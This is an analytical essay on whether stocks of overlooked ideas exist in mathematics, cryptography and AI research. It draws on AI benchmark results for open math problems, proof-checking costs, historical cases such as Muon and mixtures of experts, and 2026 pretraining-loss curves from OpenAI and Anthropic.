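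### Two laboratories, one stock

Another way to estimate a stock of insights is to count how many two laboratories find separately. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If the laboratories find *a* and *b* insights, and *m* are on both lists, the stock contains roughly *ab/m*. For example, if they find 10 and 8, with 4 in common, the estimate is 20. If the two lists barely overlap, the stock is much larger than either list.

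The method assumes that every insight is equally easy to find. In practice, both laboratories will find the easy ones first, so their findings will overlap more than the method assumes and the estimate will be too low. It is best treated as a lower limit on the total. Anthropic and OpenAI could make such an estimate from the weaknesses they reported in December 2026, but they have not said how many they found or whether both found any of the same ones.

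If two laboratories found the same weakness in the same year, that would also be evidence for a higher λ. In the simple model, the chance of this for any particular weakness is about 1 in 2,500 if λ = 0.02 for each laboratory, and 40 percent if λ = 1. But the laboratories aren't independent, because they train similar models on much the same literature and release them at similar times. That makes simultaneous discovery more likely, and could also lead several laboratories to produce a cluster together even if none knew of the others' work.

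### How much is easy?

Before October 2026, controlled tests found little sign of a large, easy stock among well-known problems.

| Date | Problems attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | 13 | 1.9% |
| May 2026 | 353 formal statements from Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| May 2026 | 492 OEIS conjectures | 44 | 9% |
| August 2026 | The same 492, at $50 each | 147 | 30% |
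| August 2026 | A random 100 of the 492, at $200 each | 44 | 44% |
| September 2026 | Bloom's 68 hard conjectures, at $300 each | 2 | 3% |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 problems chosen by OpenAI | 372 | 9% |

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solutions in the second row belong to only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. A simpler agent, which alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, could reproduce all nine solutions, though it cost more on the hardest.

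The OEIS conjectures look much easier because of how they were chosen. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini pick them from 2,649 candidates and told it to avoid famous problems and prefer ones suited to automated proof. One prolific author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them. They are good evidence that there are many easy questions few people have thought about, but a cipher in wide use or a conjecture that specialists have worked on for decades is a very different target.

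But the low scores on Bloom's 68 problems understate what the models could do. A model might find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument needs standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. The 3 percent figure was also soon out of date, since a quarter of the problems had been solved by the end of October.

Tao has criticised most of the other evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his complaint, from a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies also often don't disclose the cost, the number of attempts or how much people helped. In January, Tao had already warned that negative results rarely get published while positive ones go viral, as The Decoder reported.

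When failures go unreported, a cluster of solutions that comes from more attempts can look like a jump in ability. At a constant success rate of 2 percent, 50 attempts give one solution and 5,000 give a hundred, so someone who sees only the solutions would think the models had become a hundred times better. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, answered part of the criticism by reporting that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63 percent of the 372 results, or about 234, are full solutions. The success rate is therefore about 6 percent, or 9 percent including partial solutions.

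An experiment by volunteers shows what happens when the number of attempts rises sharply. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and invites anyone to point an AI agent at one. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the answer. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes the first burst. But according to Number 10's blog post *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026), thousands of the accepted proofs still needed human judgement, and many did not address the intended problem. For example, if a formal statement fails to exclude zero, an agent may "disprove" a deep conjecture with a trivial counterexample. The weekend certainly produced a burst of accepted proofs, but it is much less clear how many of the intended problems they settled.

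### What could spread a burst out

A burst of discoveries becomes a burst of usable results only if people can check the discoveries as fast as they arrive. Suppose the system in the simple model finds 126 insights in its first year, but experts can check only 20 a year. All 200 of the model's insights then take ten years to enter the literature, at a steady pace.

Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that there are already too few people with the skills to check all the proofs that AI systems produce. First Proof brought thirty experts together for two days to grade five systems on ten problems. That is 60 days of expert work for at most 50 solutions, all to problems with known proofs of 12 pages or less. At that rate, checking OpenAI's 372 results would take about 450 days of expert work, and many of those results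 have much longer proofs.

Machine-checked proofs remove most of this delay. The proof about zeros of the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines. Someone who trusts Lean needs to read only those nine lines to know what the program has verified. OpenAI released 372 results, 42 percent of them with a complete Lean proof. Within days it had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

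AI systems can also translate older proofs into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned two research papers on four Erdős problems into about 27,000 lines of checked proof. One of those research papers covers Problem 1196, which mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years until Liam Price, an amateur, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro. That research paper uses one method to settle several conjectures, so the method only has to be checked once for all of them.

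When Adamczewski ran a second checking program on Opus 4.8's solutions, the score fell from 147 to 144. The second program rejected the solutions to five conjectures with defective formal statements and accepted two proofs that had been too large for the first program. This correction is much smaller than the errors that human graders found in AI-written proofs a year earlier.

Practical attacks on ciphers are even easier to confirm, because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers a key, as volunteers did with the SIKE attack. Attacks that need too much computation to run, such as the one on seven rounds of AES, can't be checked this way. But the breaks that matter immediately are practical ones, so checking them would hardly slow a burst.

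Understanding new results takes longer than checking them. In an October update to his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the 372 papers once they had understood them. The time this takes would delay the second wave of results, which builds on the first. AI systems are shortening this step too. The mathematician Bryce Kerr, who wrote one of the simpler proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

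A large AI company could easily afford a wide search. One attempt at $300 on each of the 57,410 problems on Left to Solve would cost about $17 million. Each of OpenAI's October results used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Cost is a bigger constraint on harder problems, where each tenfold increase in spending yields about as many extra solutions as the one before. A company would probably solve the cheap problems quickly and then wait for a better model instead of paying ten times as much.

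Secrecy can make discoveries look more or less clustered than they were. Companies that find weaknesses in ciphers normally warn the designers before publishing, as Anthropic did with HAWK, and a series of such disclosures would spread a single burst of discoveries over months or years. Holding results back and publishing them together would make them look more clustered. All 372 of OpenAI's results became public on one day, most without the prompts used to produce them or any account of earlier attempts. Clusters measured from publication dates will therefore partly reflect when companies choose to publish.

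## Whether AI research has its own stock of unused ideas

Breaking a cipher does little to improve the AI system that broke it, but a better training method produces better models for the same money, and those models can then look for further improvements. In the stock-and-rate model, with λ = 0.02, researchers would find about 23 of 200 latent insights in six years. If each find also made the search 5 percent faster, they would find nearly all 200 in that time.

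Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought breaks this feedback loop into three links. Better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second link could be weak because research also needs chips for experiments. The main evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) concludes that the strongest claims about a shortage of chips must be wrong, though a shortage could still slow the loop later.

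### Three old ideas that paid off

The best candidate for an overlooked idea is part of Muon, an *optimizer*. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch of training examples. Most parameters are in large matrices. The usual optimizers change a matrix a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the others, while Muon changes it by about the same amount in every direction.

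It does this with a Newton–Schulz iteration. The basic version repeatedly replaces a matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. If X stretches some direction by a factor s, the next matrix stretches it by 1.5s − 0.5s³, which brings any factor between 0 and 1 closer to 1. A factor of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

Günther Schulz published the original Newton–Schulz iteration in 1933 to invert matrices, and Björck and Bowie published a version for this kind of equalising in 1971. David Carlson and colleagues trained networks with equalised changes in 2015, and Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried something similar in 2022. Both groups used methods that needed more computation than Newton–Schulz, which uses only matrix multiplication, an operation AI chips do very fast. Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language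 model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes on eight chips. Suitable chips had been on sale since about 2020, so for roughly four years anyone with eight of them could have tested the idea in an afternoon.

Image generators are a weaker example of AI research drawing on an overlooked theorem. Many of them use *diffusion*, in which a network learns to reverse a process that gradually obscures a picture with random noise. In 1982 Brian Anderson showed how to run such a process backwards. Doing so requires knowing, at each noise level, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. If the only possible "picture" were the number 5, and the noise had variance v, that direction at a point x would be (5 − x)/v, which always points towards 5. For real pictures nobody can write down the formula, so a network has to learn the direction.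 Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that a network learns it by being trained to remove noise.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues built a diffusion generator in 2015 without Anderson's theorem, and Jonathan Ho and colleagues produced high-quality pictures in 2020. Later that year, Yang Song and colleagues applied the theorem to image generation, where it explained and improved a method that already worked. For most of the 38 years between the theorem's publication and this use, no network could have learned the direction for a realistic picture, so noticing the theorem earlier would have achieved little.

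A lack of computing power delayed mixtures of experts the longest. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed them in 1991. The network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues scaled this up to thousands of experts, with a gate that runs only a few of them for each word. This lets a model have far more parameters than it uses at once. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In 1991 networks were so small that running only part of one would have saved almost no computation.

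| Idea | Old result | T | Last needed ingredient (I) | B | Ingredient age | Exposure time | Mainly waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton–Schulz in Muon | 1971 | 2017 (transformers) | 2015 (equalised changes) | 2024 | 9 | 7 | Someone to notice |
| Reverse-time equations in image generators | 1982 | 2015 (diffusion generators) | 2011 (learning from noise) | 2020 | 9 | 5 | Better networks and chips |
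| Mixtures of experts | 1991 | 2003 (neural language models) | 2017 (a gate for thousands of experts) | 2017 | 0 | 0 | Computing power |

T is much less certain here than for a cipher, because "training a network well" has no publication date. The table instead uses the year a suitable kind of network appeared. For Muon, that network is the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

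The measure also leaves out computing power, which is another ingredient. If C is the year in which ordinary research groups could afford the necessary computation, a better formula for this field is B − max(I, T, C). With C = 2020, Muon's exposure time falls from seven years to four. That is still long for such a crowded field, though much shorter than the 53 years between Björck and Bowie's paper and Muon.

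### The cost of finding out

We can check a cipher attack by seeing whether it recovers the key, and a proof by running it through Lean, but we have no such check for a training idea. Even if there are mathematical reasons to think an optimizer should work, we can't predict from them how good a language model trained with it will be. Someone still has to run the trial, so in this respect machine learning is closer to Swanson's medical example than to number theory.

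The cost of testing an idea depends heavily on the size of the training run. The AI company Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about $500,000 of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A run ten times as large cost about $4 million. The cheaper run used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about half as many as GPT-3's pretraining. At that price, a run of 10¹⁹ operations costs about $30 and a run of 10²⁵ costs about $30 million. Testing 4,000 ideas, as many as the open problems OpenAI's model attempted, would therefore cost about $130,000 at the small size and $130 billion at the large one.

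Researchers try ideas on small models first and move only the most promising to large ones. This works badly for ideas whose benefit depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. An ordinary model might need 1.1 times as much computation as a mixture of experts at 10²⁰ operations, but four times as much at 10²⁵. Someone who tested the mixture of experts only at the smaller size would see a gain of 10 percent and might reasonably drop it.

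Small tests can also make an idea look too good. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the model designs and text collections published in each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and had to repeat runs because the scores were noisy. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. Better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7, an efficiency gain of only about 24 percent a year over six years. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of data matters less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. They also think the main benefit of model research, including mixtures of experts, was to make much larger training runs possible. Their experiment was too small to measure that benefit.

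The scale of training runs also matters for the feedback loop, because the supply of chips would hardly grow during a rapid burst of ideas. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson points out that part of this gain may come from the larger run. A fairer test would use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient.

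With these invented numbers, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. Davidson considers the effect small if companies measure their progress every few months, since training runs don't grow much in that time. But a reduction of a quarter could stop the acceleration if the loop were only just strong enough to sustain it. To keep accelerating, the loop needs each doubling of research effort to roughly double efficiency or better. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say how close they are to that threshold.

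### OpenAI's loss curve

The newest evidence concerns *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50 percent.

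On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to help developers agree on shared safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent. The post adds that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Pachocki expects AI itself to contribute to these discoveries.

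Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR how quickly the loss had fallen across 13 OpenAI models. All the losses were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Up to February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

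Neither Pachocki's figures nor METR's calculation shows that the faster fall in loss came from applying old ideas. A loss curve contains no information about which ideas produced an improvement or when those ideas were first published, so even a steeper curve couldn't show an insight overhang in machine learning. The data also don't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computation.

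LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations need to be more convincing.

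Anthropic's losses give this account some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published them on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, whereas Anthropic's had kept falling. A delay at OpenAI would produce that difference. If the delay is the whole explanation, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again once the company has used up its backlog.

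Such a backlog is a kind of overhang, but its owners already know what is in it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use "algorithmic overhang" for progress that companies have discovered but not used. They worry that companies would keep improving their methods under a limit on training, building up a stock that would let them catch up quickly if the limit ended. Such a limit wouldn't necessarily add to an insight overhang.

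The shape of the curve may also partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Averages per token may not be comparable across that change. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an illusion, but Techkoll reports that two broader indexes of capability have no matching break in 2026.

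Loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A burst of old ideas applied to reinforcement learning could therefore greatly improve models without appearing in these curves.

### How large the stock could be

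The best argument for a large stock is that researchers have tested most published training ideas only on small models, or on hardware unlike what people use now. As chips improve, some ideas that were rightly abandoned become useful. Muon also shows that a valuable idea that takes little compute can go unused for years, even when many people in the field are looking for one. The NanoGPT speedrun has kept producing important ideas long after Muon arrived with the third record. Paired Head Attention, for example, came with the 58th. But the list of records leaves out all the ideas that failed, and many of those that worked may have been new.

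Magic's result supports the same conclusion. The company says its methods are more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models, so large gains were evidently available without an enormous cluster. It is not known how many of those gains began as old published ideas.

But most published ideas may not be very good. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many proposed changes to the transformer and found that most made no meaningful difference. An AI system that read every machine learning paper would find thousands of such proposals but couldn't tell from reading alone which ones to trust. Patel and Han's results also suggest that much of the progress in small models came from collecting and filtering text. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could speed up this kind of work just by trying many variations. That could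 produce a burst of progress even if the literature contained no good unused ideas.

The examples suggest that AI research has a modest stock of ideas that are ready to use now, and a larger group that will become useful only with more computing power. AI systems would probably work through the first group more slowly than through a stock of mathematical results, because every promising idea still needs experiments. But three examples can't settle this, especially since all are famous successes.

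Better evidence would come from listing the changes a company made to its training methods in 2026 and finding when the results behind each one were published. Companies have strong reasons to keep such lists secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".
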